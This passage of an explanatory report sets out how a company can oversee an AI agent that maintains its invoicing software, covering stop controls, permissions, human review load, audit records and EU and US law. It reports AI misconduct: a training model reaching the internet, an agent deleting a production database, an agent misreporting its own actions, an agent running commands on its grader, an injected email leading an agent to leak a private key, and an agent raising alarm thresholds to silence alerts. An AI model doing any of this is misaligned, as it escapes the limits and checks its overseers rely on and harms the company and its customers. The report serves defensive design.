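People may be slow to use a stop control. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet although it was supposed to work offline. The company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The wholesaler's software issues about 2,100 invoices in that time. Some events should therefore trigger the stop automatically, such as several refused requests in a row or any attempt to open the credential store. Any engineer on duty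 should also be able to trigger the stop without asking a manager.

The stop control should halt the maintenance system but leave the invoicing software running. It must also leave mitigations in place, so the discount flag should remain off. Jobs must be safe to interrupt, like the credit-note program, which skips invoices it has already credited. No person can react within the nine seconds that PocketOS's agent needed, so a stop control can't replace narrow credentials.

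### Misleading text in logs and tickets

A maintenance system reads text from people outside the company, such as customer complaints and the customer names and order notes that may end up in logs. This text can look like an instruction, either by accident or because someone wants to mislead the agent. @IT mentions a case in which an agent read an email with hidden instructions and sent a private key to an outsider.

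Because a company can't rely on the model to ignore every such instruction, it should design the system so that following one does little harm. At the wholesaler, the agent that reads complaints should have no permission to change anything. It should pass on only order numbers and a category from a fixed list, such as "wrong discount", so that the customer's words never reach an agent that can make changes. The system must never treat text in a ticket as approval, even if the writer claims to be a manager.

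Restricting network connections protects against leaks. Fu and colleagues gave their agents no direct internet access and let them reach only a short list of outside services. The person who approves an action should see the exact command and its target, not only the agent's description, which may be wrong or repeat misleading information from the ticket.

### Why its own controls must be out of reach

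Every limit described so far works only if someone other than the maintenance system controls it. A system that can grant permissions effectively has every permission it could grant, and the policy check's list doesn't restrict a system that can edit it.

The same applies to tests and monitoring. Suppose an alarm sounds when the wholesaler's software produces more than 20 wrong invoices a day. A maintenance system that gets too many false alarms might reasonably raise the threshold to 500. The discount fault, which produces 400 wrong invoices a day, would then go unnoticed. This could happen without any bad intentions on the system's part, because a change that stops an alarm can look just like a successful repair.

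An agent can also reach these controls indirectly. The program that releases software usually has broad permissions, so an agent that can edit that program's scripts can use those permissions. An agent that can create user accounts could create one that approves its own requests. The wholesaler should include release scripts, account management and the stop control in the protected group.

Staff still need to update these controls, and the maintenance system can help by drafting a change and explaining it. A person must then apply the change with credentials that the system can't use. Even a well-designed boundary can have a flaw, so the company should also monitor the protected group for changes that no person made. In an early version of one Incident-Arena task, for example, an agent was able to run commands on the machine that graded it.

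### Permissions for the invoicing system

The table combines these measures for the wholesaler. The exact numbers are examples, and each company has to choose its own.

| Action | Risk class | What the maintenance system may do | Limits outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs, measurements, code and orders | None | Read at any time | No stored credentials; customers' names masked |
| Restart a stuck program | 1 | Act, then report | One server at a time; three restarts an hour |
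| Switch off the discount flag | 2 | Act after one person approves (in advance, for an automatic rollback) | That flag only, once, within 15 minutes |
| Release corrected discount code | 2 | Act after the person responsible for pricing approves | The exact version that passed the tests; 5% of orders at first |
| Issue credit notes | 2 | Act after the accounts department approves the list | Listed invoices only, once each; $50 per note; 100 per batch |
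| Delete invoices or database fields | 3 | Propose only | Two people approve; a week's delay |
| Change tests, alarms, permissions or release scripts | 3 | Propose only | A person applies the change under another account |
| Alter or delete backups | 3 | Nothing | Separate account; no deletion before a fixed date |

Mistakes in such a table are easy to make and hard to notice. PocketOS didn't know what its token could do, and Amazon found that an engineer had more permissions than expected. The wholesaler should therefore attempt every forbidden action on a copy of its production system, using the maintenance system's credentials. If those credentials can be used to delete an invoice or raise an alarm threshold in the copy, they probably can in production too. It should repeat the test whenever somebody changes a permission or the hosting provider changes its interface.

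## Deciding what people review

Under several rows of the wholesaler's permissions table, the maintenance system can act only after a person approves. An approval protects the company only if the person would refuse a bad request, and people who see hundreds of good requests tend to stop looking closely. The company therefore has to decide which changes most need its staff's attention.

### What a reviewer can and can't judge

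Human review is most useful for questions that people can't answer from the code alone. A sales manager can say that the contracts apply the $250 limit to the whole order, even if the code and its tests apply it differently. Someone in accounts may notice that the plan for monthly invoices leaves out returned goods. An engineer may refuse to release a correct change on the last day of the month, when a mistake would do the most damage.

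Language models can miss bugs when the code doesn't reveal its purpose. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which models reviewed five short functions, each with one planted bug. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending largely on how much specialist knowledge was needed to find the bug. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate. All five reviews of it raised concerns about whether the data was sorted, then concluded that the code was correct. Five functions are too few for a reliable average, but the wholesaler's discount rule is the same kind of problem.

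People are less dependable at finding ordinary bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reviews with people's on real bugs from open-source projects. People did relatively better on maintainability (how easy the code will be to change later) and relatively worse on severe bugs and reliability. *What Is Code Review For?*, a programmer's essay, argues that companies should catch logical errors with automated tests and not blame reviewers who miss them.

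### Four forms of oversight

A person can oversee a maintenance system in several ways, which differ in when the person acts and how much they see.

| Form | Example at the wholesaler | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | An engineer approves a request to switch off the discount flag | Frequent requests become routine |
| Approving a plan | The finance department approves the design of the monthly invoice before the agent writes it | The agent may depart from the plan |
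| Reviewing samples afterwards | An engineer examines one in 20 restarts | Most bad changes escape, and the sampled ones have already taken effect |
| Supervising with power to stop | An engineer watches a canary release and can halt it | The person may notice or react too late |

Users seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of its requests to act but reject 39% of its plans. Plans may contain more to object to, so the gap doesn't prove that people read them more carefully. But it's a good reason to have a person decide on the plan before the agent writes any code.

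People also combine these forms of oversight. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. When the agent's work affects other teams, he goes back to approving each step.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, described earlier, testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

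The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so engineers might be more careful with their own company's database. Still, adding the testers' decisions to those of the automatic classifier that Anthropic tested on the same commands would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers blocked just six commands that the classifier had allowed.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its agent start in a mode that skips permission checks. If a company asks for too many approvals, its staff may switch them off. Anthropic benefits when customers let its agent run for longer, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

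Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by approving a $0 discount on the agent's advice that the contract requires it. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag, for example by reading only the files that the agent marked as risky.

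Help from a second agent doesn't necessarily prevent these errors. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) cites an older study in which programmers overlooked errors in 39% of the ChatGPT answers they checked.

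Reviewers treat some AI-written code carefully. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that reviewers on public projects took longer over agents' security-related changes and discussed them more. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers reviewed human-written code that the researchers sometimes labelled as a language model's work. Developers spent more time on code with that label but didn't scrutinise it differently. How carefully people review may depend more on the number of review requests than on who wrote the code.

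### When changes outnumber reviewers

The best evidence on review load comes from one mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached it in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

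Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Automated reviews handled much of the increase.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
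| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers can read carefully and approve without comment, so these figures don't prove that they stopped reading. But careful review didn't get faster. Among pull requests with a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the surge.

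He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise, and developers weren't unusually busy with fixes after merging AI-authored code. This is some evidence that the company could safely review less. But both measures depend on somebody noticing a fault, and nobody would have reversed the wholesaler's discount code while the invoices looked normal. The researchers warn that the measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

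*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests to popular public projects, although maintainers may have looked at some without recording it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but under 30% of those from developers who run fleets of agents. In early 2024, before such agents were in use, people reviewed only about 50% of those developers' pull requests, so the agents explain only part of the gap.

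The changes that most need review can also get the least. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when people work with AI on public projects, contributors with little ownership of the code get approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members do. The pattern is reversed for work done without AI.

### Calculating review capacity

He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as the capacity to write code, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. Suppose a maintenance system much busier than the wholesaler's makes 120 changes a day. If a person spends 20 minutes reviewing each one, review takes 40 hours a day. If an engineer can review carefully for three hours a day, the company needs 14 engineers to review every change (40 ÷ 3 = 13.3, rounded up).

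Now suppose the company grades the changes by risk. It samples one in 20 class 1 changes after release, and a person approves every class 2 and class 3 change beforehand.

| Risk class | Changes a day | Changes reviewed | Minutes each | Hours a day | Hours at 20 minutes for every change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 3.6 on average | 30 | 1.8 | 24 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 45 | 9 | 4 |
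| Total | 120 | 51.6 | | 19.8 | 40 |

Seven engineers are now enough (19.8 ÷ 3 = 6.6), even though each class 3 change gets more than twice as much time as before. Most of the saving comes from class 1.

A bad class 1 change has only a 5% chance of being in the sample, and the reviewer may still miss it. If 1% of class 1 changes are bad, the system makes about five bad ones a week, and the sample includes one about every four weeks. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch a single mistake, but it's better at finding one that recurs. The chance of sampling at least one of 14 similar bad changes is 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴), and for 59 it is 95%.

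This trade-off is acceptable only if the changes belong in class 1. If an agent could choose the class, a price change labeled class 1 by mistake would skip approval. Fixed rules outside the model should assign the class, and whoever reviews a sampled change should check its class first.

The company could also have people review changes that an agent flags as unusual. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 25% of surveyed developers already used AI to decide which changes to focus on. But the company should keep the random sample, because an agent that wrongly classifies a type of change as harmless would never flag it.

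The company also needs to repeat the calculation as the volume grows. If the system doubled its output to 240 changes a day and the company kept seven reviewers, they would have 21 hours for 39.6 hours of work. A 15-minute review would shrink to about eight minutes, unless the company hired more reviewers or limited the number of changes.

### The Amazon retail outages

Amazon had several outages on its retail website in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents in one week. In one, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. An internal document for a meeting about the outages reportedly listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. According to some reports, AI-assisted changes would now need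 a senior engineer's sign-off.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says its systems then let the engineer's error affect more than it should have. It also denies reports that engineers who use AI tools face a new approval requirement, and says the meeting was a routine weekly one.

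The accounts are partly compatible. Roytburg, citing CNBC, writes that a senior vice president told staff Amazon would add "controlled friction" to releases affecting the most critical parts of the site. Amazon could do that without a special approval rule for AI. But outsiders can't tell why someone deleted the line about AI-assisted changes, or whether it was accurate.

If Amazon's account is right, the incident involved no AI-written code, so requiring people to read all such code wouldn't have prevented it. A person was already between the tool and production, and acted on the tool's advice. At the wholesaler, an agent that advises an engineer should therefore name the document it relied on and the date that document was last updated. The engineer should also try the advice on a test copy first, and the limits on each action should apply to people as well as agents.

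### Must people read every change?

StrongDM's team forbids people to review code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) takes a similar position, that coding agents supersede human inspection. Others think businesses shouldn't run on code that nobody has read.

The best argument against requiring people to read changes is that agents review well and are improving quickly, while overloaded people often approve changes without comment. Yang and colleagues gave agents 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. An agent received credit if one of its top five comments identified the bug. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found 47.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, found 71.9%. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. On this view, people should spend their time on acceptance criteria, hidden scenarios and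 canary releases, where an hour of work prevents more harm.

The best argument for human review is that people catch bugs that agents miss. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before release, and Opus 5 missed 20.4% of those. It found 64.2% of the other half, which human reviewers had missed. Together, people and the agent would have caught 82.1% (50% + half of 64.2%). Yang and colleagues also score people alone at 50%, but that number reflects how they chose the bugs, not human skill.

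Agents also did worse on the kind of software that most companies run. Their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private codebases, partly because finding more of the bugs required knowledge from outside the change itself. False descriptions of the code could also mislead them. In one case, a code comment and the author's description both described something the code didn't do, and every model accepted this as true.

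There is also a longer-term argument for reading generated code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review article, points out that developers who stop reading it also stop making the judgements that keep a codebase maintainable. A reviewer who reads every change will know where to look when the agent fails, even if this prevents few incidents in the short term.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports releasing code without human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences. That fits the risk classes used here, although newer models may alter which changes can safely skip review.

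A randomised trial would show more clearly than further benchmarks whether people need to read class 1 changes. A company could put all its class 1 changes through the same tests and staged release, and choose at random which ones a person also reads. It would then compare incidents and wrong records over several months, long enough for silent faults to appear. If 1% of unread changes cause a problem and reading halves that rate, the company needs about 4,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 72 class 1 changes a day, that takes just over four months. The company should also test how quickly staff can repair a fault without the agent, since they might get slower if they stop reading changes, and the incident count wouldn't show this. A result for class 1 wouldn't justify leaving class 2 changes unread.

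### What a reviewer should see

A reviewer with 15 minutes can't reconstruct the whole investigation. For the discount repair, the request should contain the new test and the repriced orders, as described earlier, and also:

- the purpose of the change, with the contract clause that supports it
- the exact change and where it will take effect
- any existing tests the agent wants to change, and how many attempts it needed
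- how to undo the change, and what a rollback would leave behind
- anything the agent couldn't establish.

A persuasive explanation is a poor substitute for this evidence. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can make people rely too much on a machine's advice, but that they reduce this overreliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. A reviewer can check a $15 discount against a contract in a minute, but needs far longer to check three paragraphs about why the code is correct.

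The same research found that people rely less on a machine's answer if they commit to their own first. For an important pricing change, the company could show the reviewer a few orders and the contract, have them write down the correct discounts, and only then reveal the agent's figures.

Requests should also be small. Yang and colleagues found that agents were less likely to find a bug in a large change or one that mixed several kinds of file, and they cite earlier research that found the same for people. The odds that an agent found a bug were also about half as high in bug fixes as in new features, possibly because the agent concentrated on whether the fix worked and overlooked what else it broke. Since a maintenance system produces many bug fixes, its reviewers should look specifically at what a repair might affect elsewhere.

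### Testing reviewers with planted faults

A company can test its reviewers by occasionally planting a change that it knows is wrong. The reviewers should know that this happens but not which changes are planted, and the release process must block every planted change even if someone approves it.

Seven reviewers together have 21 hours a day for 19.8 hours of work, so the company can add two planted class 2 changes a day, each of which takes 30 minutes to review. After 20 working days, it has results for 40 planted changes. If reviewers caught 32 of them, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 91%. If they caught eight out of ten, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would run from 44% to 97%.

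The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults the reviewers missed. If they caught 16 real faults that month, there were probably about 20 (16 ÷ 0.8), so they missed about four. This assumes the planted faults were as hard to find as the real ones. Textbook bugs would make reviewers look better than they are. The wholesaler should plant faults that depend on its own business, such as a discount limit applied to each shipment, and rejected repairs, such as the one that was a cent out.

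If reviewers miss many planted faults, the company should first look at their workload and the information they receive. Punishing them may only teach them to reject everything, so the company should also count how many correct changes they reject.

### Keeping the skill to take over

Staff who only approve an agent's work may lose the ability to do it themselves, and then the ability to judge it. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes students who used AI tools without enough knowledge to recognise wrong code. They added code that seemed to work, and the errors appeared only when the software ran. Experienced engineers start with much more knowledge, but they could also fail to recognise wrong code in a system that an agent has rewritten several times.

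People may not notice that they are losing skill. *Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that people who got fluent help from a language model felt strongly that they understood but learned the least. The company therefore needs to test engineers' skill, because asking them whether they understand the code isn't enough.

One such test is the repair drill suggested earlier, in which an engineer fixes a planted discount fault without the agent. Another is to pick a recently released change at random and have an engineer explain what it does, what depends on it and how to reverse it. If nobody can, the company should stop further changes to that part of the software until somebody has studied it.

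Practice also has to be part of normal work. Each engineer could write one or two class 2 repairs a month by hand, with the agent only reviewing them. New staff probably need more practice, since they haven't yet learned the system by working on it. Once or twice a year, the wholesaler could use the stop control and run for a day without the maintenance system. Working on a test copy, staff would then have to find and diagnose at least one planted fault and release a repair, using only the tools they would have in a real failure.

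## Assigning responsibility and keeping records

When an engineer releases a faulty change, the company knows whom to ask about it, but an agent can't answer to a tax inspector, pay compensation or lose its job. So the wholesaler has to decide in advance which people and companies will answer for each change, and keep records that show who decided what.

### Who answers for a change that no person wrote

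Five parties influence what a maintenance system does. The owner of the business process decides how the software should behave. The operator runs the maintenance system and controls its permissions and tests. The approver decides whether to allow a single request. The software supplier sells the invoicing product, and the model provider supplies the language model behind the agents.

A fair starting point is that each party answers for the decisions it controlled.

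| Party | At the wholesaler | Main duties | Answers for a new discount fault if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process owner | Head of pricing (head of accounts for credit notes) | State the rules; approve the amounts that tests expect | The rule was wrong or unclear |
| Operator | Operations team | Keep permissions narrow; protect tests and records; run the stop control | The system exceeded its permissions, or a check was off |
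| Approver | A named person in pricing, with a deputy | Compare the request with the contract; refuse if evidence is missing | The request contained evidence of the fault |
| Software supplier | Vendor of the invoicing product | Correct defects in its own code; give notice of updates | The fault was in code that the wholesaler hadn't altered |
| Model provider | Vendor of the language model | Give notice of new versions; keep to its contract | The service broke a promise in the contract |

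The model provider, listed in the last row, is unlikely to accept responsibility for a wrong discount because it has never seen the wholesaler's contracts with its customers and doesn't control the tests.

This division of responsibility is internal, so customers will still hold the wholesaler accountable for its invoices, and regulators may do the same. At Knight Capital, a technician missed one server when deploying new code, but the SEC brought its case against the company.

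Each duty needs one name next to it, because shared duties are easy to neglect. For example, the operations team and the pricing department may each assume that the other has written the test cases for split orders.

### An approver in name only

A serious objection to naming an approver is that the person may be blamed without having any control. The approver may get hundreds of requests and have no time to read them, while the company still gets a signature to show an auditor. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes Johannes Walter, an economics researcher, as saying that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

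The objection is right about many approvals. Reviewers don't choose how many requests they receive. If a manager lets the volume double without adding reviewers, the manager should answer for what the reviewers then miss. Similarly, even if Amazon was right to blame the Kiro outage on user error, somebody had given that user more permissions than expected.

Removing the names would probably make things worse, though, because when a request goes to a group of seven people, each can assume another has read it. It is better to keep the named approver and check that the person really has control. The EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. These are sensible requirements for any approver, even where the law doesn't apply.

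The wholesaler can check most of it from its own records. If an approver received 60 requests in a month, spent a median of 40 seconds on each and refused none, the approval probably provides little protection. If a manager overruled every refusal, the manager is the real approver and should sign.

The approver's responsibility should also depend on what the request contained. Someone who accepts a $0 discount on a $300 order when the request includes the contract has made a mistake. If the request left out split orders, the operator is responsible for the omission.

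### What each record must hold

An auditor often starts with a result, such as an invoice for a $300 order with no discount, and works backwards. Each invoice should therefore store the software version that produced it and the feature flags that were on. The auditor can use these to find the record of the software change, which needs at least nine items.

| Item | Example for the corrected discount code |
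|---|---|
| Trigger | The metamorphic check that failed, with the time |
| Evidence | The 400 orders priced both ways, the contract clause, and every log and ticket the agent read |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version and settings, full instructions, and the tools available |
| Permissions | The account and token used, what they allowed, and when they expired |
| Change | The lines of code altered, and a code that identifies the finished version |
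| Test results | Every run, including failed attempts, and the version of the tests |
| Approvals | Who decided, when, and exactly what they saw |
| Release stages | The share of orders at each stage, and the results of each check |
| Outcome | Invoices corrected, later faults, and whether the change is still in place |

Companies can easily forget to keep the text that the agent read. If a misleading customer complaint caused a bad action, an auditor without the complaint would see only the action. The agent's refused requests belong in the record too, because several refusals before a success may mean that it was looking for a way around a limit. The model's name alone isn't enough to identify the version that acted, since a provider may update the model without renaming it.

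The wholesaler could check whether its records are complete by giving one to an engineer who didn't work on the change. The engineer should be able to rebuild the version, repeat the tests and explain a particular invoice without asking anyone.

### Why an agent's explanation isn't proof

If someone asks an agent why it switched off the discount flag, its language model generates an answer from the text of the conversation. The answer may give a convincing reason that had no effect on the decision. Reasoning the model wrote before acting is somewhat better evidence because it could have influenced the action, but it can also leave out what mattered.

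After deleting PocketOS's database, the agent wrote what Crane called a confession. The command it had sent and the permissions of its token explained the incident, and investigators could have established both without the confession. An agent can misreport even its own actions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in some of OpenAI's tests.

An experiment can test a stated reason. Suppose the agent says it switched off the flag because of a clause in a contract. On a test copy, the wholesaler could give the agent the recorded input 20 times with the clause and 20 times without it. If the agent switches off the flag 19 times in each group, the clause probably made little difference. The experiment needs the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn. It also can't prove what happened in the original run, because it shows only how the agent tends to behave.

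The explanation is still useful as a lead. If the agent mentions a particular price list, an investigator knows where to look first.

### Protecting records from alteration

Programs outside the agent should write the records. The policy check can log every request, and the release program can log every release. The agent may add notes, as long as they are clearly its own. The log should be in a separate account that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

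A hash chain makes any alteration visible. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data, and even a tiny change to the data almost certainly gives a different code. The program calculates each record's hash from the record itself and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is the nth record, hₙ is its hash and H is the hash function. If somebody alters record 50, its hash and all later ones no longer match. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the wholesaler should send the latest one to an outsider, such as its external auditor, every day. Nobody can then secretly rewrite anything older than a day.

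A hash chain can't reveal that a record was false from the start or that nobody wrote one. A separate program should therefore compare the log with production each day. Every version in use should have a release record, and every token should have an approved request.

Evidence often includes customers' names and addresses, which the company may have to delete later. If it stores this data separately and puts only a hash of it in the chain, it can delete the data without breaking the chain.

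### The laws in December 2026

Several laws affect these choices, but each binds only certain companies.

| Law | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Companies that file reports with the SEC, and their auditors | In force |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms | In force |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, importers and distributors of products with digital elements | Reporting duties apply; most others start on 11 December 2027 |
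| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and some other suppliers, through national law | Covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Suppliers and users of AI for listed purposes | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Most of these rules don't apply to an unlisted wholesaler that writes software only for its own invoices, but it still has duties under contract, tax and data-protection law.

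The **Sarbanes-Oxley Act** requires a company's management to assess its internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures that keep its accounts reliable. An outside auditor who examines that assessment must follow *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors of listed companies. An amended version of the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026.

The Act doesn't specify how to manage software changes, but auditors care about these changes because software calculates many of the amounts in the accounts. *Process Elements*, a guide from the software vendor TIBCO, lists program changes and access to programs and data among a company's general IT controls. If the discount fault went unnoticed for a 90-day quarter, the wholesaler would overstate its sales by $540,000.

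If the maintenance system releases ten changes a week, it produces about 520 versions a year, too many for an auditor to test. The auditor has to rely on the release process and examine a sample of its records. If 5% of changes had no valid approval, a sample of 25 would have more than a one-in-four chance of including none of them. A program can check all 520 for missing approvals, but it can't detect whether the approver read the change.

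*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (European Commission, 2024) sets out DORA's detailed rules for financial firms. For every software change, a firm must document the purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome, and name who will abort or reverse the change if it fails. The firm must uniquely identify both the people and the systems that access its information, so an agent cannot use an engineer's account. It must also review access rights to systems that support critical functions at least every six months.

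Under one rule, a firm may normally keep production data in a test environment only if it has anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised the data. Exceptions need approval and apply only to specific tests for limited periods. A bank that wants its agents to replay real payments would normally have to replace customers' names first, while keeping the amounts and dates that make the test useful.

**Cyber Resilience Act.** Duties to report vulnerabilities and incidents began on 11 September 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. They apply to the vendor of the invoicing product, not to a wholesaler that uses it. If the wholesaler started selling software that its agents had built, it would probably count as a manufacturer under the Act.

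The Act covers software products but distinguishes them from services provided only remotely, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. This distinction matters for a maintenance system that runs partly in the vendor's cloud. *The new CRA guidance in practice*, a summary of official guidance by the security firm SCHUTZWERK, gives three conditions for treating the cloud component as part of the product. The component must process data remotely, the product must lose a function without it, and the manufacturer must have developed it or taken responsibility for its development.

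**Product liability.** The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is unlikely to help overcharged customers. Only natural persons can claim under it, not companies, and they can claim only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, which doesn't cover a $15 overcharge. The directive also excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*.

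The directive matters more when software can injure someone. Suppose the maintenance system alters the program that controls a warehouse conveyor, and the conveyor injures a visiting driver. If the wholesaler developed the program for its own use, it may count as the manufacturer. If a supplier sold the program, the supplier remains liable for changes it authorised. The wholesaler takes on a manufacturer's liability if it makes a substantial change without the supplier's authorisation and puts the result into service. Unless product-safety rules set another threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, alters an existing one or increases the risk.

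Good records could decide such a case. A company that modified a product can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its change didn't affect. If the driver's claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

**AI Act.** A maintenance system that repairs an electricity company's billing software would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. Invoicing isn't one of the high-risk areas listed in Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*. Critical infrastructure is listed, but mainly for AI that protects people or property from physical harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, excludes AI intended solely for automation or service efficiency from the definition of a safety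 component. Recruitment software can be high-risk because employment is a listed area, and the European Commission's *Employment* gives tools that match and rank job applicants as an example.

The amendment moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and credit assessment, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028. Once the rules apply, the Act's text, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the supplier to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias. The company that uses the system must monitor it, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and report serious incidents.

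A maintenance system could bring older software under these rules by accident. According to the amended text on EUR-Lex, high-risk systems already in use before the start date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent that adds applicant ranking to an old personnel system might end that exemption, or it might turn ordinary software into a high-risk system. The release process should require a lawyer to review any new feature that evaluates people.

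These laws also give companies reasons both to keep records longer and to delete them sooner. Users of high-risk AI must keep its logs for at least six months. Under DORA's rules, financial firms must keep evidence of incidents no longer than necessary. People can bring product-liability claims up to ten years after a product goes on sale or into service, or up to 25 years for injuries that appear late. A company could keep records of changes, approvals and test results for the longest period that applies, and delete customers' details much sooner.

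### Does an agent satisfy separation of duties?

Separation of duties means that nobody can both make a change and authorise it. It protects against fraud as well as mistakes. For example, an engineer who operates the maintenance system could instruct an agent to give a friend's company a 20% discount. If the engineer can also approve the change, the agent makes the fraud easier, because the engineer doesn't have to write the code.

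DORA's rules, which have the clearest wording, require the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. An agent that writes, approves and releases its own change fails this requirement. Having a second agent approve the change hardly helps if the same team writes the instructions for both agents, because that team then controls both the change and its approval.

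A person's approval satisfies the rule only if that person is independent. An engineer who asks an agent for a repair is not independent, even though he wrote none of it. At the wholesaler, the agent writes the discount repair, someone in pricing who didn't ask for it approves it, and a separate program releases exactly that version. This separation is sound as long as the operations team can't approve changes or bypass the release program.

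Approval in advance is harder to judge. At autonomy level 3, the system restarts programs on a list that an independent person has approved. DORA's rules refer to "functions" and don't explicitly require a person to decide on each change, so a firm could argue that approving the list covers each restart. The argument is reasonable because the approver knew exactly what the system would do.

The same argument is weaker at level 4, where the agent writes new code and releases it after automatic checks. In its favour, a separate department may own the checks, and the agent can't alter them. But that department has approved a process without seeing the change, and the rules aim for an objective evaluation of changes. A wrong change can also pass every check, so a financial firm shouldn't assume that passing counts as approval without first asking its auditor and its supervisor.

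Firms can make emergency changes before assessing and approving them, provided adequate safeguards are in place. For example, an agent could switch off a faulty feature at 3 a.m. under a rule that someone had already agreed to, and a person would review the decision in the morning. The record should mark emergency changes to show how often they happen, because a firm that labels half its releases as emergencies has in effect abandoned prior approval.

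### Contracts and insurance

Contracts often limit how much a supplier will pay if something goes wrong. Suppose the wholesaler's contract for the maintenance system caps liability at one year's fees, or $60,000. If a fault undercharged 400 orders a day by $15 each and the customers refused to pay the difference, the losses would reach the cap in ten days. The $3 million credit-note error described earlier would be 50 times the cap. The wholesaler's own limit of $5,000 per batch protects it far better than the contract does.

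Under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can limit or exclude what a manufacturer owes an injured person, so a liability cap agreed between two companies doesn't bind that person. A manufacturer that has paid compensation can try to recover it from other liable companies, but it may have agreed to waive this right against a small software supplier.

The contract should also entitle the wholesaler to notice before the model changes and to copies of the supplier's logs after an incident, and it should state clearly which modifications the invoicing vendor authorises. The wholesaler should know before the first repair whether the vendor will end its support once an agent has edited the code.

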